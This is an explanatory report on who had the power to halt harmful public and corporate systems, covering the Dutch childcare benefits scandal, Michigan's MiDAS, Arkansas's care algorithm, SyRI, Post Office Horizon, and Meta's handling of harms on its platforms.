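No law required all-or-nothing repayment. In 2009 the department asked the state's lawyer whether it could reduce a benefit to zero when parents had not paid their share of childcare costs. He advised assessing each case and setting a lower amount, but said the stricter reading of the law could be argued. The department chose the stricter reading without asking ministers to decide, and sought confirmation from the courts.

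Its managers later tried to soften the policy. In September 2014, after staff reported very large repayment demands, they decided that the department could award benefits proportionally, and they confirmed this in February 2015. The committee could not find out what became of the decision. The managers had the formal authority to make it, but the harsh demands continued.

### Two ministries and a phone call

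Three state secretaries for finance, the junior ministers in charge of the tax authority, dealt in turn with the policy of full repayment. In October 2012 officials warned the first, Weekers, that some demands were as large as a typical annual salary. On 17 December he approved a plan to collect only the unpaid share. Two days later the Council of State upheld full repayment in a similar case. His officials then told him that the law left no alternative, and he dropped the plan.

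His successor, Wiebes, wrote on a memo in November 2014 that an outsider would wonder why parents had to repay everything. His officials asked the Ministry of Social Affairs to change the rules, and he agreed to telephone its minister, Asscher, if the ministry refused. Its officials refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes and he forgot about it, so he never made the call. Asscher testified that he never saw a proposal to change the law. In July 2015, Asscher's officials told him that the issue was no longer a priority for Wiebes, which the tax authority's former head said he could not explain.

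Social Affairs spent more than three years on a different solution, in which the government would pay childcare providers directly, but dropped it in April 2018. The ministry's former director-general told the committee that with hindsight he might also have sought emergency legislation for parents already in debt.

Ministers complained of a "layer of clay" inside the tax authority that stopped bad news from reaching them. The committee accepted that officials had told them too little, but also found that they had not asked whether individual cases were part of a wider problem. Some of what they did hear misled them. In 2016 Wiebes became suspicious and asked for a briefing on one childcare agency. The briefing persuaded him that many of the parents using the agency had behaved badly.

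### Parliament as lawmaker

In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax authority depart from the rules when they had unforeseen and unfair effects. The cabinet refused on the grounds that the department had to run like a machine and exceptions would get in its way. Members of the Tweede Kamer drafted an amendment to add such a clause but never put it to a vote.

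In November 2010 the house passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent agencies rather than from parents who had acted in good faith. Ministers replied that these parents could sue the agency, but the agency at the centre of the debate had been bankrupt for six months. The house did not pursue the matter. Years later it voted down a motion to collect only the unpaid share from parents caught up in another agency's fraud.

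Parliament also acted on bad information. In September 2017 a member asked whether the sudden stops had caused parents unnecessary harm. Wiebes answered that there was no sign of it, although the national ombudsman had described the harm in detail a month earlier. He told the committee that his answer had been "idiotic".

### The Council of State

Once the Council of State upheld the strict reading, the tax authority treated it as binding. The Council's judges thought the legislation dictated the outcome, so they held that they did not need to test whether a demand was proportionate. The committee wrote that parents "for years did not stand a chance" (translated).

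Two law professors who advised the committee disagreed about whether the department could still have changed its policy. Marseille was convinced judges would have accepted a proportional policy if the department had chosen one at the start. Zijlstra thought the rulings had left the department almost no legal room, and that the judges would probably not have changed their minds earlier even if asked. Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that the tax authority should have been the first to reinterpret the law because it was in the best position to see the consequences.

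On 24 April 2019 the Council ruled that the authority could not reclaim a whole benefit over a small unpaid amount. On 23 October 2019 it abandoned the all-or-nothing reading altogether. Parliament had not changed the text in the meantime, which weakens the argument that the law had left the judges no choice.

Parents did win some earlier cases. On 8 March 2017 the Council ruled that the department had broken its own rules when it stopped one CAF 11 family's benefit. The department responded by asking the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, for more documents. She said the department did not carry out the ruling until December 2019.

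### The ombudsman and the 2017 memo

The national ombudsman, like Australia's, can only investigate and recommend. When González Pérez approached the office about CAF 11, it sent her back to the tax authority's complaints department more than once before opening an investigation in November 2016. Its August 2017 report recommended apologies and compensation. Officials told ministers that CAF 11 was an isolated case and that the department had already changed its methods in 2016. At first the government offered apologies only to parents who turned out to have been entitled to the benefit.

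The department's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen-Schlangen, had already gone further. When the ombudsman's investigation began, managers asked her, as the new coordinator for professional standards, to look into CAF 11. In a memo of 13 March 2017, she concluded that the department had acted reprehensibly and advised compensating the parents. The managers discussed the memo the next day, but only as a matter of procedure, and chose to reassess each family individually. They never filed the memo with the minutes.

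The memo resurfaced on 4 June 2019, and officials cited it in a fact sheet for the state secretary, Menno Snel, the next day. By 7 June they had removed the reference, and the committee could not establish who was responsible. The head of the tax authority said nobody realised at the time that they could have reached the same conclusion two years earlier. The Tweede Kamer received the memo in October 2020 without its most important passages. It got the full text on 4 December, after committee members read the missing advice aloud at a public hearing.

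Palmen-Schlangen is now the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. In October 2026, Palmen-Schlangen answered questions from a member of parliament about new delays (*Antwoord op vragen van het lid Moinat*, 2026).

### What stopped, and when

| Practice | When it stopped | What brought this about |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping benefits for whole groups of parents | 2016, according to the tax authority | The committee did not establish this |
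| Use of nationality in the risk model | October 2018 or later | The 2020 committee did not investigate this |
| The "intent or gross negligence" label on requests for instalments | Late 2019 | Press reports and pressure from the Tweede Kamer |
| All-or-nothing repayment | 25 December 2019 | The April 2019 ruling, then a decision by two state secretaries on 9 October |

The Council's April ruling triggered the end of all-or-nothing repayment. Snel learned of the practice only from a memo about that ruling, and told his officials to be more lenient. He and his counterpart at Social Affairs then decided on proportional repayment. The Council's October judgment came two weeks after their decision and removed any remaining legal doubt. The cabinet then made the change by decree, although the tax authority had believed for years that this required a new law.

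Compensation instead resulted from questions that journalists from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws sent the finance ministry on 28 May 2019 about its evidence in CAF 11. Officials checked their records, and within a week the head of the tax authority concluded that the parents were right. Snel then wanted to pay them, but the government waited for an outside committee's advice because it feared setting a costly precedent. Most CAF 11 parents had their money by 24 December.

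It is harder to say who halted the risk model. The data protection authority could ban unlawful processing of personal data, but its 2020 ruling came well after the period it covered, so it cannot explain why the tax authority stopped using nationality. Removing one indicator is also not the same as switching off the model. The committee's report gives no date for the model's shutdown and does not identify who ordered it, because its instructions excluded risk profiles that used nationality. By contrast, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a separate government risk-profiling system, in 2020.

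The department can still set a benefit to zero. It did so in 4,500 cases for 2020, according to an official answer published by 1848.nl, a site that collects Dutch parliamentary papers. It did this because it could not establish that the parents had used any childcare, not because a signature was missing.

### The cost of a late halt

The harm continued after the demands stopped. An official committee led by Mariëtte Hamer examined what happened to children the authorities had removed from affected families, and in June 2025 the cabinet responded with measures to support them, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026). In November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den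 Haag*, asked the government about the ruling on 3 December.

Senior officials and politicians also disregarded repeated warnings about the compensation scheme, which delayed help for genuine victims, according to internal emails and memos seen by the newspaper NRC. Seven people closely involved in assessing claims told NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, as reported in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That would come to at least €600 million. The 20,000 figure is the sources' estimate, but the documents make the warnings harder to dispute.

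### When everyone can leave it to someone else

| Who could have acted | First documented warning | Time until 25 December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits department | State lawyer's advice, 2009 | About 10 years |
| Tweede Kamer | Its own motion, 22 November 2010 | 9 years 1 month |
| Council of State | A case it decided on 24 August 2011, at the latest | At least 8 years 4 months |
| State secretaries for finance | Memo of 2 October 2012 | 7 years 2 months |
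| Minister of Social Affairs | Note about large repayments, early 2013 | Nearly 7 years |

Any one of these institutions could have ended or prevented the practice without the others' agreement. Parliament could have changed the law at any time, the judges could have read it differently, as they eventually did, and the department could have chosen a proportional rule in 2009. Having several institutions with this power did not make a halt more likely, because each had a respectable reason to think the decision belonged to someone else. The department relied on the judges, who relied on the legislation. Finance ministers said Social Affairs was responsible for the policy, and in 2014 Asscher told the Tweede Kamer that help for the parents was a matter for the state secretary for finance.

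Weekers approved a softer policy, the department's managers voted for one, and Wiebes supported one. Each attempt to soften the policy depended on another body to finish it, and lapsed when that body ruled differently, refused or failed to report back. The benefits department answered to one ministry and carried out the policy of another, like Aghion and Tirole's subordinate with several superiors. The committee found that the department had wide freedom to decide how to run the scheme.

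### What parliament could find out about itself

The Tweede Kamer told its first committee to concentrate on ministers and top officials. It left its own role out of the assignment but allowed the committee to mention that role where it had been prominent. The committee blamed "cabinet and parliament" together for a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and listed the missing hardship clause first among the moments when people could have chosen differently. The second committee concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law.

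Public records such as bills, amendments and votes show what a parliament did, but the first committee could not use them to explain why members dropped the hardship amendment. It called ministers, officials and other insiders as witnesses, but not the legislators of 2005. Its members also had their parties' interests to consider. In his speech presenting the report, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, van Dam (2020) listed colleagues from the VVD and PvdA, the two parties that governed together when the fraud campaign intensified. Those members sat alongside opponents from other parties, which makes the findings harder to dismiss as partisan than those of the 737 MAX report, which Democratic staff wrote.

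Parliament was also judging a court whose independence it has to respect. The committee declined to comment on individual rulings but concluded that administrative judges had neglected their duty to protect citizens.

A Dutch cabinet needs the confidence of the house, so a parliamentary inquiry can have consequences that Australia's Royal Commission could not impose. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, 29 days after the first report. Policy moved more slowly after the second report. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024), the cabinet in office left the substantive reply to its successor, which sent it in December 2024, more than nine months after the report.

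## Court records: MiDAS, Arkansas home care, SyRI and Post Office Horizon

A court, unlike an ombudsman, can order a government agency to stop. Litigation over four automated public systems, in Michigan, Arkansas, the Netherlands and Britain, produced records showing who could have halted each one. A judge brought about the halt in only two of them.

### Michigan: fraud findings by computer

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after a deep recession, and the state's auditor thought it might be missing millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

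A 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how the system worked:

1. MiDAS compared employers' records with what claimants had reported and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire about possible fraud that did not explain the discrepancy.
3. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. MiDAS treated silence as intentional fraud. It treated some multiple-choice answers the same way, even from a claimant who said she had not meant to mislead anyone.
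4. It issued the finding, usually at night, with a demand for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, MiDAS had the debt taken from tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires an intention to mislead, which MiDAS could not detect. The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, but the agency let the software decide. CSG also advised the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to accuse claimants of fraud, and to spread earnings evenly over time when it had no credible figures, much as Robodebt later did. In May 2015 one of the five claimants, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She had not answered a questionnaire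 posted to her online account, which she had stopped checking regularly once her benefits ended.

The error rate comes from the agency's own review with the US Department of Labor, which found that 20,965 of 22,427 cases, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that this figure applied to cases the computer had handled alone. The full review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

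| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44%, or about 9,900 |

Findings that an investigator had looked at were wrong less often, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. The error rate was still very high, at 44%, and one likely reason is that staff applied the same decision rules as the software. Adding a person to the process would not by itself have fixed those rules.

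The reversals show that the fraud accusations were wrong, but not that the claimants owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The state had a financial interest in whether such cases counted as fraud. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

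### Who switched MiDAS off

Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, with authority to approve any change to the system. Stephen Geskey, the lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In a 2021 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the record did not show whether he had told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. The judge was deciding whether the case should go to trial, so he had to read disputed evidence in the claimants' favour, and his account is not a final finding of fact.

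In April 2015 several claimants sued the agency in federal court, together with the car workers' union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal aid group. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) reported the centre's complaint that the system fined people without any human oversight. Around August, Moffett-Massey told the agency to turn off automatic fraud decisions. She testified that staff had warned her the system was finding fraud too often.

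By her account, a warning from inside the agency led to the switch-off. The lawsuit and bad press may have made her more willing to listen, but no judge had yet ruled. The Department of Labor emailed her on 4 September, after the switch-off, to say that an automated system could not make fraud findings. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations, so she seems to have stopped the practice because its results were wrong, without accepting that it was unlawful.

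Turning off the automatic decisions left in place the findings MiDAS had already issued. The agency kept collecting money from Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants, until July 2016. In the settlement of the 2015 lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings and to review them. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement codified practices the agency had adopted after its own halt. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified. The lawsuit and the law made the director's decision harder for a successor to reverse.

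### Arkansas: an order and an emergency rule

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of help disabled people received at home under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into "Resource Utilization Groups" based on an assessment and allotted hours by group. Many of the programme's 8,800 recipients lost hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Those who sued alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

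A judge temporarily barred the department from reducing the claimants' hours, and the state's supreme court upheld that order in November 2017. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had adopted the algorithm without proper public notice, and barred it from using the algorithm at all until it had properly enacted a rule.

Within the week, a committee of legislators approved an emergency rule allowing the department to carry on. Arkansas law lets an agency skip public notice when there is "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare. The department argued that Griffen's order had created the emergency by leaving it with no way to assess anyone. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, thought the department could have gone back to letting nurses decide.

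Griffen suspended the emergency rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the department in contempt (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). The department then took public comments, held five hearings and enacted a permanent rule. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October, so the algorithm was out of use for about four and a half months. During that time, almost 2,400 applications for help and more than 2,800 overdue reassessments piled up. The department had no substitute ready, and much of the harm from the halt fell on the people waiting.

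In April 2019 the state's supreme court overturned the contempt finding, five to two. The majority held that the emergency rule satisfied Griffen's order, which had required only a properly enacted rule. Chief Justice John Dan Kemp dissented because he thought the department had got around the order by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Both readings are plausible, which shows the weakness of an order based on procedure. Griffen had not ruled that the algorithm gave people too little care, so the department could comply without restoring anyone's hours.

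The department chose to replace the algorithm anyway and began using a different method in January 2019. By April, about 30 people had told Legal Aid that they had lost their place in the programme under the new method.

### SyRI: a ruling on the law itself

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Five organisations and two individuals sued over it. *SyRI risk profiling*, by Privacy First, one of those organisations, describes secret algorithms screening entire neighbourhoods. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, published on 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life.

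The judges decided that the government's interest in catching fraud did not justify the intrusion on privacy, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. In Michigan, by contrast, the figures on wrong accusations came out only after the agency had stopped.

The government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. Privacy First says several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already given up SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, although the group has an interest in crediting its own case.

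The ruling ended SyRI but did not settle whether the government could combine people's data to look for fraud under another law. In December 2020, the same month it published its first report on the childcare benefits scandal, the Tweede Kamer passed a bill letting public bodies and private companies pool data against fraud and crime. Opponents nicknamed it "Super SyRI", and the Dutch senate approved it in 2024. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported in 2022 that officials had kept running similar checks on poor neighbourhoods after the judgment. An agency that loses on human rights grounds has to do more than the Arkansas department did, but it can still ask parliament for a new law with more safeguards.

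### Horizon: the Post Office as prosecutor

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office for use in its branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the person running the branch. In England and Wales, it also prosecuted hundreds of branch operators itself, using the right of private bodies to bring criminal cases. The Post Office ran the system, relied on its data as evidence and decided whom to prosecute, so it could have stopped the prosecutions without anyone's approval.

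The Post Office had notice of trouble with Horizon in 2004, when an expert in a civil dispute over a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, concluded that the equipment there was defective. It settled the case, and prosecutions continued for years afterwards.

On 15 July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at the firm handling the Post Office's prosecutions, warned it about Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had served as its expert witness. Clarke wrote that Jenkins had known of bugs in Horizon and failed to disclose them. He advised that this had put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor, and that it should not use Jenkins as an expert again.

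The Post Office wound down its Horizon prosecutions, ending them by 2015. Clarke's advice is the most likely reason, because the prosecutions had depended on an expert who could vouch for the system. But ending new prosecutions did not help the postmasters already convicted, whose lawyers learned of the advice only in 2020, during the appeals.

555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former postmaster, sued the Post Office in the High Court. The Post Office agreed to pay them £57.75 million in December 2019. Days later Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He did not order the Post Office to stop using Horizon, and his court could not overturn criminal convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after considering each one, and in 2024 Parliament passed an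 Act that quashed hundreds more at once.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has so far published little on who decided what, though it held 226 days of hearings and took oral evidence from 298 witnesses. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published Volume 1 in July 2025. It contains 17 first-hand accounts of what happened to people and 19 recommendations, mostly on compensation, and leaves the decisions to prosecute for later. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote on 8 July 2026 that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes, which cover the history of Horizon from its beginnings. He had already sent warning letters to those he intends to criticise in Volumes 2 and 3. He decided to publish all five together because he thought readers could not properly understand the events from any one alone.

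### Why courts act late

| System | What stopped | Trigger | Warning interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Automatic fraud findings, about August 2015 | Staff warnings to the director | About 4 months from the federal lawsuit, and about 22 months if Geskey gave his advice by the launch |
| Arkansas algorithm | Its use for all recipients, May 2018 | Griffen's order | At least 6 months, from the supreme court's ruling in November 2017 |
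| SyRI | The whole system, February 2020 | The Hague judgment | Between 13 and 25 months, from a lawsuit begun in 2018 |
| Horizon | Prosecutions, by 2015 | Probably Clarke's advice | Up to about 2 years from that advice, and about a decade from the Cleveleys report |

Judges cannot open a case themselves. Someone must first suffer or face harm, find out what caused it, and find a lawyer, and each step takes time. MiDAS made this harder because its notices explained little and often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. People profiled by SyRI were even less likely to know it, but Dutch law allowed organisations to sue on behalf of the public. In the federal case over MiDAS, *Zynda et al v. Arwood et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that one claimant with a right to sue is enough when people challenge a government policy as a whole.

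People who take too long to find out they were wronged can lose their claim. In 2019 Michigan's supreme court limited a class action over MiDAS to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the suit began, according to the State of Michigan (2022). By that March, the system had been running for 17 months. Of the roughly 40,000 people it had wrongly accused, about 3,000 shared the $20 million settlement that a judge approved in January 2024. The judge congratulated their lawyers on recovering everything their clients had lost "or better", given the supreme court's limits, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

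Courts can act sooner mainly through temporary orders. To get one, the Arkansas claimants had to show only that they would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The state's supreme court did not require them to use the department's own appeals process first. A judge can therefore order a halt on incomplete evidence, which the FAA was unwilling to do after the second 737 MAX crash. But the Arkansas order protected only the people who had sued, and everyone else waited until May 2018.

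The number of people a ruling helps depends largely on what the claimants challenge. Griffen's order and the SyRI judgment covered everyone affected because the claimants challenged the rule or law behind the system. In *Cahoo* the claimants tried to represent everyone MiDAS had accused, but the judge refused, so the few who had sued could argue only about their own notices. Even a ruling that covers everyone affected binds only the bodies that took part in the case, and only on the point the judge decided. A different department can build a similar system, and so can the same department under a new rule.

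Courts also differ in what they may order. The federal judge in *Zynda* could require Michigan to change its procedures, but the US Constitution barred him from making the state repay money it had already taken. Claimants had to seek repayment in the state courts, and they did not get a clear right to damages until the Michigan Supreme Court decided *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* in 2022. MiDAS had stopped making findings seven years earlier, so the ruling could deter other agencies but came too late to halt the system.

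Individual officials face an even weaker threat. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeals like Michigan's were unlawful. This rule is most likely to protect officials who run the first system of its kind, since nobody has yet had the chance to sue over one.

Litigation is often better at establishing what happened than at stopping it. For example, a witness for the Michigan agency said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Mendyk. But the system's log showed the word "batch", its label for an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Michigan settled the class action, however, and the immunity ruling ended the claims against the two supervisors, so no trial examined who had received Geskey's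 advice and ignored it.

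## Leaked documents and trial evidence: harms on social media platforms

No official body has examined a social media company's decisions as closely as the House committee examined Boeing's. One reason is that nobody had to approve the products. The FAA certified the 737 MAX and a Cabinet committee approved Robodebt, so investigators could start from an approval file, but Instagram never needed a licence and its engineers change it all the time. The harm is also harder to see, because a post or photo filter reaches millions of people and may help cause it in some of them, while the evidence stays on the company's computers. For 30 years, US law has also protected platforms from liability for what their users post.

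The public therefore gets most of its information from employees who leak documents, consultants the companies hire, and lawsuits. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In mid-2018 about 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, which had no staff or offices in the country. These details come from the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by BSR, a non-profit consultancy that Facebook paid to review the platform's effect on human rights there. Local organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country.

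Local groups could report posts, but they had no say over the rules or the number of people enforcing them. One person told BSR that Facebook seemed to have "outsourced the job to us". A forum of Facebook managers approved changes to the rules, and the hardest cases went to the chief operating officer and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In August 2018 the company employed 60 people who could review posts in Burmese, or one for every 333,000 users.

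The closest thing to an official inquiry was a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission, set up in 2017, which could not compel Facebook to give evidence. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). In late August the mission called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It described social media's part in spreading hate speech as "significant" (Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018).

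When those findings came out, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages and banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. That was about six years after the first warnings and a year after the expulsions began. The UN report probably triggered the bans, but it can't explain everything Facebook did that year. The share of removed hate speech in Myanmar that Facebook's own systems found had already risen from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018. One person told BSR that the company started to act only after an open letter from local groups drew attention.

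Facebook accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 it had not done enough to prevent people using its platform to incite violence. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) lists steps the company had taken. It now had 99 Burmese-language reviewers, removed misinformation that could lead to imminent violence, and limited the spread of some violent posts while reviewers checked them. In the third quarter it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech, 63% of which it had found before anyone reported them. These figures count only what Facebook caught, so they don't measure how much it missed.

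Few people in Myanmar wanted Facebook switched off. Activists organised protests on it, and one told BSR that "we desperately want Facebook to succeed". The state had the power to block the site, but the army was among the site's worst abusers. The army ordered a block in February 2021, just after seizing power in a coup, to try to silence its opponents.

Facebook's distance from Myanmar made it slow to respond to warnings. But BSR also doubted that the company could have banned the generals if it had employed people there, because the army could have threatened them.

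BSR kept editorial control of its report, but it was not asked to conduct a fact-finding mission or an audit, and the report quoted outsiders but no Facebook employees. The report shows that local groups raised concerns, but not who received them or why that person did nothing. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised the review for looking to the future and passing over the company's past conduct. According to Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, the UN mission had asked for a more demanding, independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. The mission had also asked Facebook for figures on hate speech in each country but did not receive them.

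### A ranking change that staff could only propose

Facebook's ranking software decides which posts people see first, so changing it can limit harm without removing posts. In 2018 the company began scoring posts by the reactions they were likely to provoke, counting a reshare five times as much as a like. Its integrity staff, who work to reduce harm on the platform, found that favoring posts likely to be reshared in long chains spread false and divisive material. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped favoring such posts if they were about politics or health, and it was making similar changes in a few countries, including Myanmar.

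That April, Anna Stepanov, who led an integrity team, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of posts. By her account of the meeting, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it significantly reduced the measure of interaction that the ranking formula was designed to raise. The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange in 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left. Facebook replied that society's divisions had been growing for decades and that its ranking formula was not their source.

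Stepanov's team could test a change, measure its effect and recommend it, but only Zuckerberg could approve it for all users. His condition also put the burden of proof on the people asking for caution, who had to show that the safer formula had little downside, while nobody had to show that the existing one was safe. The FAA had done the same when it asked for proof that the 737 MAX was dangerous.

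### Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery

In October 2019 Instagram withdrew filters that made users look as if they had had cosmetic surgery, while it reviewed its policy. The argument over the filters had not yet reached Zuckerberg. In November Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president of product design, emailed other executives proposing a ban on them. She cited mental health experts' concerns, according to Silicon Republic.

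Lawyers later showed the executives' emails to a Los Angeles jury. The Jerusalem Post reported that one option was to lift the ban but stop recommending the filters to users. Staff said this option posed "a notable well-being risk" but would do less damage to user growth. Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs, warned that if Meta lifted the ban, people would "rightly" accuse it of putting growth first. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to lift it.

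Zuckerberg decided in April 2020 to allow Instagram filters that altered the face, saying there was "demand" for them. Stewart replied that she would support him but did not think it was "the right call given the risks", as quoted in Hermiston Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg may be hiding a dirty secret*. Instagram kept its ban on filters that openly promoted surgery.

Mosseri defended the outcome in court in February 2026, saying the company was trying "to be as safe as possible but also censor as little as possible" (Fortune, 2026). This is a reasonable defence, since adults may want to alter their own photographs, but it fits poorly with emails that compared the options by their effect on growth. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company prohibits filters that promote cosmetic surgery, changes in skin colour or extreme weight loss.

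More than 30 states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that Zuckerberg had vetoed a ban on the filters, according to Fortune (2023). The emails describe the same decision as lifting an existing ban. The difference matters because the filters were already out of use, and Stewart was asking only to keep them that way. The disclosed emails mention no condition for bringing the filters back, such as evidence that they did not harm teenagers.

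At GM, the executives who could order a recall did not discuss the ignition switch for nine years. Zuckerberg had the recommendation and the staff's assessment of the risk, and he rejected the recommendation. Better reporting lines would not have changed his decision, and a reluctant board could not have overruled him, since he controls a majority of the shareholder votes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had both formal and real authority, and the safety staff had neither.

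Safety staff also needed approval to expand their teams. In 2021 Clegg recommended that Zuckerberg hire more people to work on users' wellbeing, calling the need "increasingly urgent". The states alleged that Zuckerberg ignored the request for months. When Clegg asked again that November, Susan Li, a finance executive, told him that staffing was too "constrained".

Even when executives accepted there was a problem, the remedy could take years. Guy Rosen, a Meta vice-president, wrote in 2018 that adults could find children on Instagram and send them explicit messages. Meta introduced a tool to blur explicit images about six years later, according to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026).

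### The 2026 trials

Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles returned verdicts against Meta in 2026, and a settlement cut short a federal trial in Oakland.

| Allegation | Court and result | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta misled users about safety and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation | New Mexico: $375 million in penalties, March | It has been open about how hard it is to find bad actors and harmful content, and will appeal |
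| Its platforms harm children's mental health | New Mexico, second phase: $567 million and changes to the platforms, August | It protects teenagers well, the claims misrepresent the facts, and it will appeal |
| Instagram addicted a young woman who had joined at nine | Los Angeles: the jury found Meta to blame | Mosseri testified that some people use Instagram too much, and preferred the term "problematic use"; Meta appealed in July |
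| Meta designed its features to addict children and collected data on under-13s without their parents' consent | Federal court in Oakland: settled for $17 billion, August | Mosseri defended its record on child safety and privacy before the trial ended |

The New Mexico jury had to decide whether specific public statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and the head of safety, Antigone Davis, had misled users. Lee reported for the Associated Press that the jury worked through a checklist of things the state said Meta had failed to disclose, including its trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13 and the role of its algorithms in promoting harmful content. The state asked for more than $2 billion and won $375 million, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026).

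In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ordered Meta to limit how its chatbots interact with children, cap the hours that people under 17 can spend on its platforms, and improve its handling of reports of child sexual abuse. The two awards came to $942 million, and Meta's profit for 2025 was about $60 billion, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate, Meta earns the total in about six days. Its share price hardly moved.

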